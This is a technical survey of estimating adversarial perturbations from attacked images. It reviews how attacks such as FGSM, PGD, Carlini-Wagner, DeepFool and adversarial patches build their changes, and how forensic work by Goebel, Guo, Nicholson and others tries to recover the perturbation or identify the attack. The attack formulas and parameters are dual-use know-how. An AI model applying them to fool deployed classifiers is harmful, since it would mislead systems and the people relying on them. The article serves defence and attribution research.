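# Estimating adversarial perturbations from attacked inputs: methods and limits

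## What an adversarial perturbation is and what estimating it means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" beside a nearly identical copy that the same network labels "turtle".

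The usual notation is additive. Write x for the clean input, δ for the true perturbation and x′ for the adversarial example that results:

x′ = x + δ

An image is a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), and the perturbation δ is a list of the same length. The victim model is the classifier the attacker computes δ against. Its defender normally sees only the attacked image x′. Estimating the perturbation means working back from x′ to δ, and the result is the estimated perturbation, δ̂.

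Small changes to individual pixels can alter a model's output because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

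Attackers keep δ small by choosing a norm and limiting δ's size under it to a budget ε. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an ℓ∞ budget as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change. Typical ℓ∞ budgets run from 4/255 to 16/255, the range that *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so this range allows changes of 4 to 16 levels.

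The choice of norm already shapes the perturbation. Most attacks start from the gradient of the victim's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and the gradient g gives the rate at which it rises as each pixel brightens. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, write down the best single step under each norm. Take three pixels with g = (6, −3, 2):

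- Under ℓ1 the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient. With ε = 0.07, δ = (0.07, 0, 0).
- Under ℓ2 the step is proportional to the gradient. With ε = 0.07, δ = (0.06, −0.03, 0.02).
- Under ℓ∞ only the signs count. With ε = 0.03, δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03).

### How attacks produce δ

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is the ℓ∞ step just shown: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss. It needs one gradient computation. FGSM raises or lowers every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, whether the pixel shows an animal or blank sky, so δ has in effect two values. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

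Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that move in smaller steps. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a step of size α along the sign of the gradient, returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its limit, and repeats. The perturbation reaches ±ε at pixels whose gradient keeps its sign and ends somewhere in between at pixels whose gradient flips. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

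The random start matters for recovering δ because the same image, network and budget can yield many different perturbations that serve the attacker about equally well. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same image, the runs reached very similar losses at points that were far apart, with angles close to 90° between them.

The ℓ2 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) does not cap the size of the perturbation. It minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f compares the victim's score for the label the attacker wants with its highest score for any other label, and falls to zero once the wanted label is ahead. A search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. The changes are larger where they shift the scores most, and the total size of the perturbation varies from image to image. Yao and colleagues report an average ℓ2 size of about 0.33 with c = 1 on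 CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

DeepFool also uses geometry to look for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that the boundary between two classes is flat and the shortest way across is perpendicular to it. The attacker takes that step, linearises again at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation δ is the sum of the steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 length of 0.0019 times that of the image, about 25 times smaller than the 0.047 for FGSM at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

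The perturbation in a patch attack need not be faint. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printable sticker trained across many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work almost anywhere. A network classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, then as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside it. Here δ is zero outside the patch and large inside it. The equation x′ = x + δ still holds formally, but the patch replaces the original pixels, so the pixels inside it carry no trace of the clean image. Some later work keeps the change inside the patch within an ℓ∞ budget, which does leave a trace of the clean image.

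Because of these differences, a perturbation may reveal which attack method produced it. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) found that a network given the true δ could identify the attack method far more often than one given only x′. But the attack-identification classifier in *PRAT* (2023) often confused DeepFool, CW and a related attack, NewtonFool, all of which make nearly invisible changes tailored to each image.

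Saving the image also changes the perturbation's pattern slightly. A pixel that is already fully white cannot get brighter, so an FGSM perturbation has gaps there, and image formats round every value to a whole number from 0 to 255. According to Carlini and Wagner, rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 but does affect their own attacks, which make much smaller changes. If δ is defined as the difference between the two saved images, x′ = x + δ holds exactly.

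### Why x′ alone does not settle δ

The defender has n known numbers, the pixel values of x′, and 2n unknown ones, the pixel values of x and δ. Subtracting any candidate δ from x′ gives a matching clean image. Knowing the attacker's budget helps little. Suppose the attacker used an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Each value could have changed by any whole number of levels from −8 to +8, which gives 17 possibilities (fewer near pure black or white). That makes 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, pairs (x, δ) that fit the same x′.

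A defender who has the victim model can discard the candidates for x that the model labels the same way as x′. That still leaves an enormous number, since most tiny changes to a clean image do not alter its label. Knowing the attack method helps more. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, write the attack as a function, δ = A(x, f, ε), where f is the victim model. A defender who knows A, f and ε can test a candidate x by attacking it and checking whether the result is x′. She still has to find good candidates, and with PGD she also needs the random starting point.

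Gong and colleagues considered attacking x′ itself, in the hope that a second attack would undo the first, but judged that this needs extra assumptions and might not recover the true perturbation precisely. The defender would have to guess the attack method, the budget and the original label, and the gradient at x′ is not in general the gradient at x.

So every method has to add assumptions about clean inputs, perturbations, or both. It can assume, for example, that clean inputs resemble the images used to train a denoiser, a network that turns an altered input back into a clean one. It can also assume that perturbations are combinations of known attacks. Thaker and colleagues make assumptions of both kinds and ask when the answer is then unique. An answer is identifiable when the observations and assumptions together determine it uniquely. A wrong assumption leads to predictable errors.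 For example, a method that assumes clean photographs are smoother than they are will attribute ordinary film grain to the attacker.

Detection and robust classification are related problems that are easier to pose than estimating δ. Detection means deciding whether an input was attacked. A rough measure of how far x′ lies from normal images may be enough for that, which is why Gong and colleagues consider detection the simpler task and suggest using it first, to pass suspicious images on to an estimator. Robust classification means labelling x′ correctly, which need not involve δ. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples labelled 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack, but it does not estimate δ. Even a defence that reconstructs the image can restore the label with a poor reconstruction, because x̂ only has to fall on the correct side of the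 class boundary.

### How an error in the image becomes an error in the perturbation

Most methods estimate the clean input first and subtract. If x̂ is the estimate of x, then what is left over, the residual x′ − x̂, serves as the estimated perturbation. Substituting x′ = x + δ gives

δ̂ − δ = (x + δ − x̂) − δ = x − x̂

The error in the estimated perturbation is therefore the same size as the error in the estimated clean input, in any norm and at every pixel. The three-pixel example below illustrates this, using the ℓ∞ step from earlier as the perturbation.

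| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input x | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.964 |
| True perturbation δ | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.052 |
| Adversarial example x′ | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Estimated clean input x̂ | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.968 |
| Estimated perturbation δ̂ = x′ − x̂ | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.041 |
| Error δ̂ − δ = x − x̂ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.014 |

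An error of length 0.014 is 1.5% of the length of the clean input, which most people would call a good reconstruction, but it is 27% of the length of the perturbation. The estimated perturbation has the correct signs but not the equal magnitudes characteristic of an FGSM perturbation.

The magnification is the ratio ‖x‖/‖δ‖, which can be much larger for real attacks than in this toy case. With the GoogLeNet averages above, a reconstruction error of 1% of the image's length is about a fifth the size of an FGSM perturbation, but about five times the size of a DeepFool perturbation. Against DeepFool, the defender would do better to leave the image unchanged (x̂ = x′, so δ̂ = 0), which gives an error of exactly ‖δ‖, or 0.19% of the image's length. A low reconstruction error therefore means little unless it is compared with ‖δ‖.

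The identity applies only to estimates made by subtraction. Thaker and colleagues fit the clean signal and the perturbation together and, in practice, allow a small remainder that belongs to neither, so the errors in the two estimates need not match exactly.

### Who wants δ, and what they hope to learn from it

In forensics, an investigator who has found an altered image may want to know what the attacker changed and which part of the picture the change was meant to affect. Attribution means also identifying the tools, and perhaps the people, behind the attack. A defender might use either to prepare for the next attempt.

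DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded much of the early research through its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme. In a July 2020 notice, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)*, the agency sought automatic ways to reverse-engineer the "toolchains" behind falsified media and attacks on machine learning. Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reported that the first phase was to produce algorithms that identify toolchains, and the second to build databases of them for attribution and defence. Gong and colleagues acknowledge RED support. Herd's *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program* describes a two-year, $971,000 award to Feizi at the University of Maryland, with three partners at Johns Hopkins, including René Vidal, who worked on the sparse-recovery research above.

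The agency's notice discusses tools and adversaries but not perturbations. Papers in this field often fail to distinguish three things that one might infer from x′, and success in inferring one does not imply success in inferring the others.

The narrowest target is the perturbation δ, a list of numbers that an experimenter who kept the clean image can check pixel by pixel. A broader target is the attack method and its settings, such as the budget, the step size and the victim model. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) estimates these settings directly, without reconstructing δ. Even a perfect estimate of δ may not identify the method. For example, PGD with a single step of size ε from the clean image is the same as FGSM, so both produce the same perturbation. Knowing the method doesn't determine δ either,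 as the random restarts showed.

Learning about the attacker is a separate problem. *SHERLOC* (2026) aims to recover an opponent's characteristics, but there are formal limits on how much anyone can recover. Attack methods, and sometimes finished attacks, are also public, which makes this harder in practice. Brown and colleagues point out that someone can compute a patch once and share it over the internet for others to print, so the person who uses the printed patch may have had no part in making it.

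## Attack settings read from pixel statistics (Goebel et al., 2021)

Goebel and colleagues estimate the settings of an attack, not the perturbation. Their system takes an image and predicts whether it was attacked, whether the method was FGSM or PGD, which of two networks was the victim model, the step size and, for PGD, the number of steps. They hope that these settings leave statistical traces common to many images, even though δ differs from one image to the next.

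### Three versions of the same image

Signs of an attack are hard for a network to detect in a photograph because the image content varies much more than the perturbation. An FGSM step of one brightness level, for example, is tiny compared with the differences between a dog and the grass behind it. Goebel and colleagues therefore compared the raw image with two kinds of preprocessing borrowed from image forensics.

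One is a Laplacian high-pass filter, which slides this 3×3 grid of weights over each colour channel:

```
1   1   1
1  −8   1
1   1   1
```

The filter sums each pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. The weights sum to zero, so a patch of uniform colour gives 0. An evenly darkening sky also gives 0, because the brighter neighbours on one side cancel the darker ones on the other. Noise that independently moves each pixel up or down by one level does not cancel, and it gives the output a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5 levels. Edges and fine texture also pass through the filter, so the output does not show δ alone.

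The other kind of preprocessing is the co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of brightness values appears side by side. For horizontal neighbours in one colour channel X, with rows m and columns n, the entry for values i and j is

C(i, j) = Σₘ,ₙ [X(m, n) = i] · [X(m, n+1) = j]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With 256 brightness levels, the matrix has 256 × 256 cells. Horizontal and vertical pairs in three colour channels make six matrices, and stacking them gives an array of 256 × 256 × 6, which the network treats as an image with six channels.

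Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the counts cluster along the diagonal where i = j. In a flat patch at level 100, every pair falls in the cell (100, 100). After an FGSM attack with a step of one level, the pairs fall in (99, 99), (101, 101), (99, 101) and (101, 99), and the last two cells lie off the diagonal. Larger steps move the counts further from the diagonal. A 256 × 256 image has about 65,000 horizontal pairs per channel, enough to show even a slight broadening. A drawback is that the matrix discards all information about where each pair was in the image.

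### One classifier with thirteen classes

Goebel and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and resized them to 256 × 256 pixels. They attacked two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label. They ran FGSM with step sizes of 1, 2 and 3 brightness levels, and PGD with the same step sizes and 8, 12 or 16 steps.

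The classifier was trained only on the extreme settings, which were FGSM with step sizes of 1 and 3, and PGD with the same step sizes and 8 or 16 iterations. These six settings for each of two victim models, plus untouched images, make thirteen classes. The middle values, a step size of 2 and an iteration count of 12, were used only at test time.

The classifier is itself a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to the new inputs and the 13 outputs. To answer a broader question, such as whether an input was attacked, the system adds up the outputs of the classes in each group and picks the group with the largest sum. The score for "attacked" is the sum over twelve classes, and the score for "PGD" is the sum over eight.

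A weighted average then turns the outputs into a parameter estimate:

P_est = Σ Pᵢyᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Both sums run over the classes in the winning group, yᵢ is the output for class i, and Pᵢ is the parameter value that class i represents. Suppose the PGD group wins, with outputs totalling 0.3 for the 8-step classes and 0.6 for the 16-step classes. The estimate is then (0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 16) / 0.9, or 13.3 steps. The estimate for a 12-step attack is correct only if the outputs split evenly between the 8-step and 16-step classes. Training does not encourage such a split, because every training image belongs to exactly one class.

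### Detecting the attack and naming its source

Goebel and colleagues score the classification tasks by mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precision for each class. Average precision for a class is 1 if all its true members rank above all other images when sorted by the classifier's score for that class, and it falls as other images rank above true members.

| Task | Raw image | Laplacian | Co-occurrence |
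|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked or not | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
| Untouched, FGSM or PGD | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Untouched, ResNet50 victim or VGG16 victim | 0.925 | 0.834 | 0.865 |
| Full attribution (method and victim together) | 0.907 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| All 13 classes | 0.928 | 0.766 | 0.835 |

Preprocessing helps with detection and with telling FGSM from PGD, but it hurts when the task depends on the victim model. Goebel and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence tended to do best overall, but on these five tasks the raw image has the higher average, 0.920 against 0.891.

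The errors on individual classes show that the classifier often confused the two victim networks. With co-occurrence matrices, it put 75% of the one-level FGSM attacks on VGG16 in the matching ResNet50 class and only 24% in the correct one, perhaps because an FGSM perturbation consists of +ε and −ε whichever network it came from. The networks differ in where the plus and minus signs fall, and a count of neighbouring pairs keeps little of that information. The Laplacian version keeps positions but had trouble with PGD. For attacks on ResNet50 with 16 steps of size 3, it chose the correct class 30% of the time and the matching VGG16 class 41% of the time. On raw images, the classifier got every PGD class at least 95% right, but it mistook 24% of the one-level FGSM attacks on VGG16 for unattacked images.

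False alarms would be a problem in practice. Even with co-occurrence matrices, about 6% of untouched images received one of the attack labels. At that rate, if one image in a thousand were attacked, there would be roughly 59 false alarms for each real attack.

### Do the parameter estimates beat a constant guess?

For the parameters, Goebel and colleagues report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The simplest baseline for judging these errors is a system that ignores the image and always gives the middle value. If the test set holds equal numbers of images with 8, 12 and 16 steps, always answering 12 gives errors of 4, 0 and 4, and an RMSE of √(32/3), or 3.27. For equally common step sizes of 1, 2 and 3, always answering 2 gives an RMSE of √(2/3), or 0.82.

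| Parameter | Raw image | Laplacian | Co-occurrence | Always the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM step size | 0.491 | 0.469 | 0.509 | 0.82 |
| PGD step size | 0.567 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.82 |
| PGD number of steps | 4.17 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 3.27 |

All three versions do worse than the constant guess at estimating the number of steps, assuming each step count is equally common among the PGD test images. The paper does not state this assumption outright, but it fits the description of the values as sampled from those sets. If 12-step attacks made up less than about 27% of these images instead of a third, the co-occurrence version would do slightly better than the constant guess. Either way, it is hard to argue that the system measures step counts.

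The errors probably come from the settings left out of training. On the settings used in training, the co-occurrence version almost never confused 8 steps with 16, yet its overall mean squared error was 3.42², about 11.7. Estimates must fall between 8 and 16, so the estimate for a 12-step attack can be off by at most 4, and 12-step attacks can account for at most 5.3 of the 11.7. Most of the remainder must come from 8- and 16-step attacks with a step size of 2, which was not used in training. Their typical error works out at more than 5 steps out of a possible 8, so the estimates tended towards the wrong end of the range. The classifier may have been responding to the total distance a pixel could travel, since 8 steps of size 2 can move a pixel as far as 16 steps of size 1 unless the perturbation budget limits the movement.

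The step-size estimates beat the constant guess, but they show little sign of interpolation either. A classifier that recognised steps of 1 and 3 perfectly, and answered either 1 or 3 whenever the true step was 2, would have an RMSE of √(1/3), or 0.58. The reported figures lie close to that on both sides. For FGSM with co-occurrence matrices, where confusion between steps of 1 and 3 was negligible, an RMSE of 0.509 implies a typical error of about 0.88 on the held-out step size of 2, where the largest possible error is 1.

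Goebel and colleagues suggest that the raw image carries the most information, which helps on the classes seen in training but makes overfitting more likely, and that the two filtered inputs reduce this overfitting. The raw image did worst on step counts, which fits this explanation, but it beat co-occurrence on FGSM step sizes, which fits less well.

Goebel et al. also note that their estimate, a weighted average of training values, can never fall outside the training range, so a PGD attack with 100 steps would be estimated at 16 steps at most. They recommend training on more attack methods, victims and parameter values. That would widen the range, but the held-out results suggest that the training set would also need to include the values in between.

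### Other attempts to recover the settings

Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had asked much the same question a little earlier in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*. They trained small networks to distinguish FGSM, DeepFool and CW attacks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the networks identified the attack method in 50% to 78% of cases, where chance is 33%. Attack settings were harder to identify. The classifier could not distinguish three values of DeepFool's overshoot, the small extra push past the class boundary, on CIFAR-10, and it scored 32% on three FGSM budgets (0.03, 0.1 and 0.2) on MNIST.

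The MNIST failure is odd, because the budget should be easy to estimate there. The digits sit on a black background, so a background pixel that FGSM has brightened has a value of exactly ε. A fault in training seems a more likely cause than Dotter and colleagues' suggestion that attacks with different settings may look alike. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, later identified both the victim model and which of 20 budgets was used in FGSM attacks on MNIST, with 99% accuracy.

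Guo and colleagues used three attacks, five victim models and 20 values of one setting per attack. Treating each combination as its own class, as Goebel and colleagues did, gives 300 classes. A network trained on those classes got 61% of ImageNet examples right overall (94% for FGSM, 63% for PGD and 26% for CW). This order makes sense because ε is easier to read from FGSM's uniform changes than from PGD's uneven ones, while CW's setting κ, the margin by which the attacker's chosen label must lead, affects the pixels only indirectly.

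Their alternative is a single network that outputs the attack, the victim and a number for the setting. The part that estimates the number also receives the attack scores, because a setting of 50 means different things for FGSM and CW. Another component learns from pairs of clean and attacked images to estimate how the attack changed the network's internal features, which is a kind of perturbation estimate, though not in pixels. Adding this component cut the RMSE on ImageNet modestly, from 7.25 to 6.79.

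The full system identified the attack correctly for 99.8% of ImageNet examples and the victim for 97.8%. Its RMSE was 6.79, with FGSM and PGD budgets ranging from 10 to 200 brightness levels and κ from 5 to 100. Always guessing the middle value for each attack would give an RMSE of about 50 on Guo and colleagues' test set, which has equal numbers of examples per setting. The system's estimates therefore clearly contain information about the attack settings, unlike the step counts of Goebel and colleagues.

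It is less clear how well the result holds for realistic attacks. Nineteen of the 20 budgets are above 16/255, the top of the usual range, and a change of 200 levels would ruin most photographs. The test set also uses the same 20 budgets as the training set, so the experiment does not show whether the regression can estimate budgets between those values.

Other researchers have tried to recover less than the full settings. The PRAT project (2023) aims to identify only the algorithm that made a given example, and its developers had to assemble a large database of attacked images to train on. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) use classes that stand for an algorithm together with its parameters, and Souri and colleagues recognise the algorithm from an estimated perturbation; later sections cover both. More recent work addresses other questions. Yao and colleagues (2025) infer properties of the victim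 model, and *SHERLOC*, which cites the papers by Goebel and Guo, is about the opponent.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2023), in *SEA*, object to training a classifier on finished adversarial examples, because an attack would have to happen thousands of times before a defender had enough examples to learn from. They study attacks that query a model many times, and they analyse the logged sequence of queries with a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between unobserved stages. One incident is enough to produce a fingerprint, and the system then recognised a second incident of the same attack more than 90% of the time. They also found bugs in a public attack library from the logs, which showed that two of its attacks sent over half their queries twice.

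Gao and colleagues treat two attacks as the same if they behave the same. They do not claim to identify the exact algorithm, since infinitely many programs could have produced the same sequence of queries. Their method also needs the logs, so it cannot help an investigator who has only the altered image, or work against an attacker who computed δ on a private copy of the victim model and submitted only the result.

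## Residuals from JPEG compression (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023)

An investigator who has only the altered image can estimate the perturbation with software that almost every computer already has. Nicholson and Emanuele compress the image as a JPEG, decompress it, and subtract the result from the image they started with:

δ̂ = x′ − JPEG(x′)

The decompressed image is the estimate of the clean one. Nicholson and Emanuele call the residual a "fingerprint" and train a network to identify the attack method and its budget from it. Computing the residual requires no training or access to the victim model, but the network that classifies it needs many labelled examples.

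The idea comes from work on defences. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted that most image collections consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation would almost certainly push an image out of the set that JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might bring it back. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several transformations as defences, including JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100, a setting that Nicholson and Emanuele took from them.

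### What JPEG removes

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at lower resolution, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block's 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average, and the others give the strengths of wave patterns that range from broad to fine. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by q but cannot undo the rounding, so a coefficient c comes back as q · round(c/q).

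The steps are larger for fine patterns, because people are bad at judging exactly how strong a fine pattern is. In the usual table for brightness, the steps range from 20 to 242 at quality 25, 10 to 121 at quality 50, and 5 to 61 at quality 75. Most fine-pattern coefficients in a photograph are smaller than half a step, so they round to zero and the detail disappears.

The DCT is linear, so, as *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out, each coefficient of the attacked image is the clean coefficient plus the attack's own. JPEG rounds the sum. Here are four cases with a step of 10:

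| Clean | Attack adds | Received | After JPEG | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +4 | 44 | 40 | +4 |
| 2 | +2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 43 | +4 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 40 | +8 | 48 | 50 | −2 |

Only the first residual is correct. The second is half attack and half image detail. The third has the wrong sign because the clean value lay near a rounding boundary. In the fourth, the attack is larger than half a step, which is the maximum size of a residual coefficient, so most of the attack passes into the compressed image.

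The estimate is exact when the clean coefficient is already a multiple of the step and the attack adds less than half a step. This is roughly the case when the clean image was a JPEG of the same quality and hasn't been resized since. Classifiers usually work on resized images, though, and resizing shifts the coefficients away from multiples of the step.

An unattacked photograph leaves a residual too. JPEG represents a sharp edge as a sum of many fine patterns, and rounding them produces ripples beside the edge in the compressed image. The same ripples appear in the residual with opposite sign, together with small jumps at the block boundaries. In a standard textbook block compressed at quality 50, the average error is about 5 brightness levels per pixel, which is within the range of typical ℓ∞ budgets. Photo analysts use a similar subtraction, called error level analysis, to look for edited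 regions, but critics say interpreting the results is subjective.

### How much of the attack ends up in the residual

The residual would equal the perturbation only if JPEG discarded every frequency in the attack and kept every frequency in the photograph. Photographs nearly meet their part of this condition, but attacks do not. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) measured the spectra of 5,000 images and found that clean images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while PGD perturbations have theirs spread almost evenly across frequencies. JPEG therefore leaves the low-frequency part of the attack in the image. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) tried to separate FGSM and PGD perturbations from images with wavelets, another way of splitting an image into frequency bands, but none of the wavelets it used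 separated them completely.

The classification results of Dziugaite and colleagues give an idea of how much of the perturbation remains after compression. They attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, compressed them at quality 75, and classified them with OverFeat, which labelled 58% of the clean images correctly.

| FGSM budget | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
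| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

At the smallest budget, JPEG removes enough of the attack to restore many labels. At 10/255 it restores few, so an effective part of the perturbation must remain in the compressed image and be missing from the residual. Dziugaite and colleagues also took the change JPEG made to each image at the smallest budget, randomly shuffled its values, and added it back. Accuracy fell to 7%, below that of the attacked images. The size of the JPEG change therefore does not explain the recovery, which is consistent with the residual containing some of δ in the right places.

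Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, examined the pixels directly, for perturbations aimed at image generators instead of classifiers. Before compression, the histogram of differences from the clean images had two peaks, as expected when an attack pushes most pixels towards +ε or −ε. After JPEG compression at quality 25, it had a single peak and looked like Gaussian noise. The differences after compression are x̂ − x, the error in the estimated perturbation with its sign reversed. Styborski and colleagues conclude that random compression errors have replaced the optimised signal. The histogram does not quite establish this, because it doesn't show where each error occurs, and errors that look random in aggregate may still correlate with the perturbation pixel by pixel.

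### The compressed-sensing alternative

Nicholson and Emanuele also tried compressed sensing, a technique for rebuilding a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. It relies on sparsity, which means that a suitable transform can describe the signal with few non-zero coefficients. The usual optimisation problem is

minimise over s: ½‖y − MΨs‖² + λ‖s‖₁

Here y holds the measurements, for example a sample of the pixels of x′, and M picks out the same pixels from a full image. Ψ turns the coefficients s into an image. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the measurements, and the second, an ℓ1 norm with weight λ, drives most coefficients to zero. The reconstruction is x̂ = Ψs, and subtracting it from x′ gives the estimated perturbation. The method assumes that a photograph is sparse and an attack is not, so the sparsest image that fits the sample should be close to the clean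 one.

Guo, Rana and colleagues used a variant as a defence. They dropped half the pixels at random and looked for an image that fitted the remaining pixels while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. They noticed that this also altered the structure of detailed regions, but expected little harm because no adversary had designed those changes. That expectation is reasonable if the aim is a correct label, but if the aim is to estimate δ, the changes become part of the estimate.

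Another drawback of the ℓ1 penalty is that, if M keeps every pixel and Ψ preserves lengths, the residual doesn't show how the attack changed large coefficients. The solution moves each coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 5, coefficients of 44 and 48 become 39 and 43, so both leave a residual of 5, whereas JPEG with a step of 10 leaves residuals of 4 and −2.

### Seventeen classes of attack

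The experiment used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and an undefended ResNet50 as the victim model. The five attacks included PGD under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, and the Square attack, which finds its perturbation by random search instead of gradients. Nicholson and Emanuele ran the four attacks that had a budget at four sizes each. They treated each combination of attack and size as a separate class and gave the fifth attack one class, for a total of 17. The dataset had 124,156 training examples, or about 7,300 per class, and 52,283 test examples.

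Another ResNet50 learned to name the class. Nicholson and Emanuele trained it four times on each kind of input.

| Input to the classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| JPEG residual, quality 75 | 85.05% ± 0.83 |
| JPEG residual, quality 25 | 84.49% ± 1.46 |
| Compressed-sensing residual | 55.39% ± 1.87 |
| Attacked image | 54.84% ± 15.62 |

Guessing would score about 6% if the classes were equally common. The JPEG result is 85.05% in the paper's abstract and 84.49% in its list of contributions. Both figures appear in the results, the first for quality 75 and the second for quality 25. They differ by less than the variation between training runs.

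A threefold change in quality may make so little difference because two effects roughly cancel. Suppose an attack moves each pixel of a grey image up or down by 8 levels at random, which changes a typical DCT coefficient by about 8. At quality 75, half a quantization step is as little as 2.5, so much of the change to the broad patterns passes into the compressed image. At quality 25, half a step is at least 10, so the residual can hold most of the attack, but it also holds far more of the photograph.

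Compressed sensing did no better on average than giving the classifier the unprocessed attacked image. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that JPEG benefits from its model of human vision, since other studies had found that attacks concentrate in particular channels of the colour space JPEG uses. The experiment does not isolate that cause, and the loss of information in large coefficients could also explain the result.

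### Which attacks the classifier confused

The classifier made most of its mistakes on attacks with small budgets. It recognised ℓ∞ attacks consistently except at the smallest size, and had more trouble with PGD under ℓ2. JPEG is a poor defence against large perturbations, as Dziugaite and colleagues showed, but its residual is easier to classify when the perturbation is large. More of the perturbation then remains in the compressed image, but more also ends up in the residual, where the amount of image detail hardly changes.

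Nicholson and Emanuele then made the task harder by adding PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The classifier still scored 97.18% on true perturbations, but its accuracy on JPEG residuals fell to 72.11%. Among the ℓ2 PGD attacks, it tended to misclassify all but those with the largest budgets.

That is unsurprising because these perturbations are so small. The usual input for ResNet50, a 224 × 224 colour image, has 150,528 values. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 brightness levels, and a budget of 0.4 allows about 0.26. JPEG errors of even one level are several times larger.

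A network can also reach high accuracy through a shortcut, and Nicholson and Emanuele looked for two. If each attack degraded images by a characteristic amount, the classifier could identify the attack from the amount of noise alone. They plotted two measures of image quality against each other for every attacked image and saw no obvious clusters by attack. The classifier could also infer the attack from the victim's wrong label if each attack favoured certain labels. However, PGD and Square under ℓ∞ produced much the same labels at every budget. For example, both most often moved images of tench, a freshwater fish, to the same other class. Neither check is conclusive, as Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge for the first, but the second makes it unlikely that the classifier relied on the victim's mistakes instead of the perturbation.

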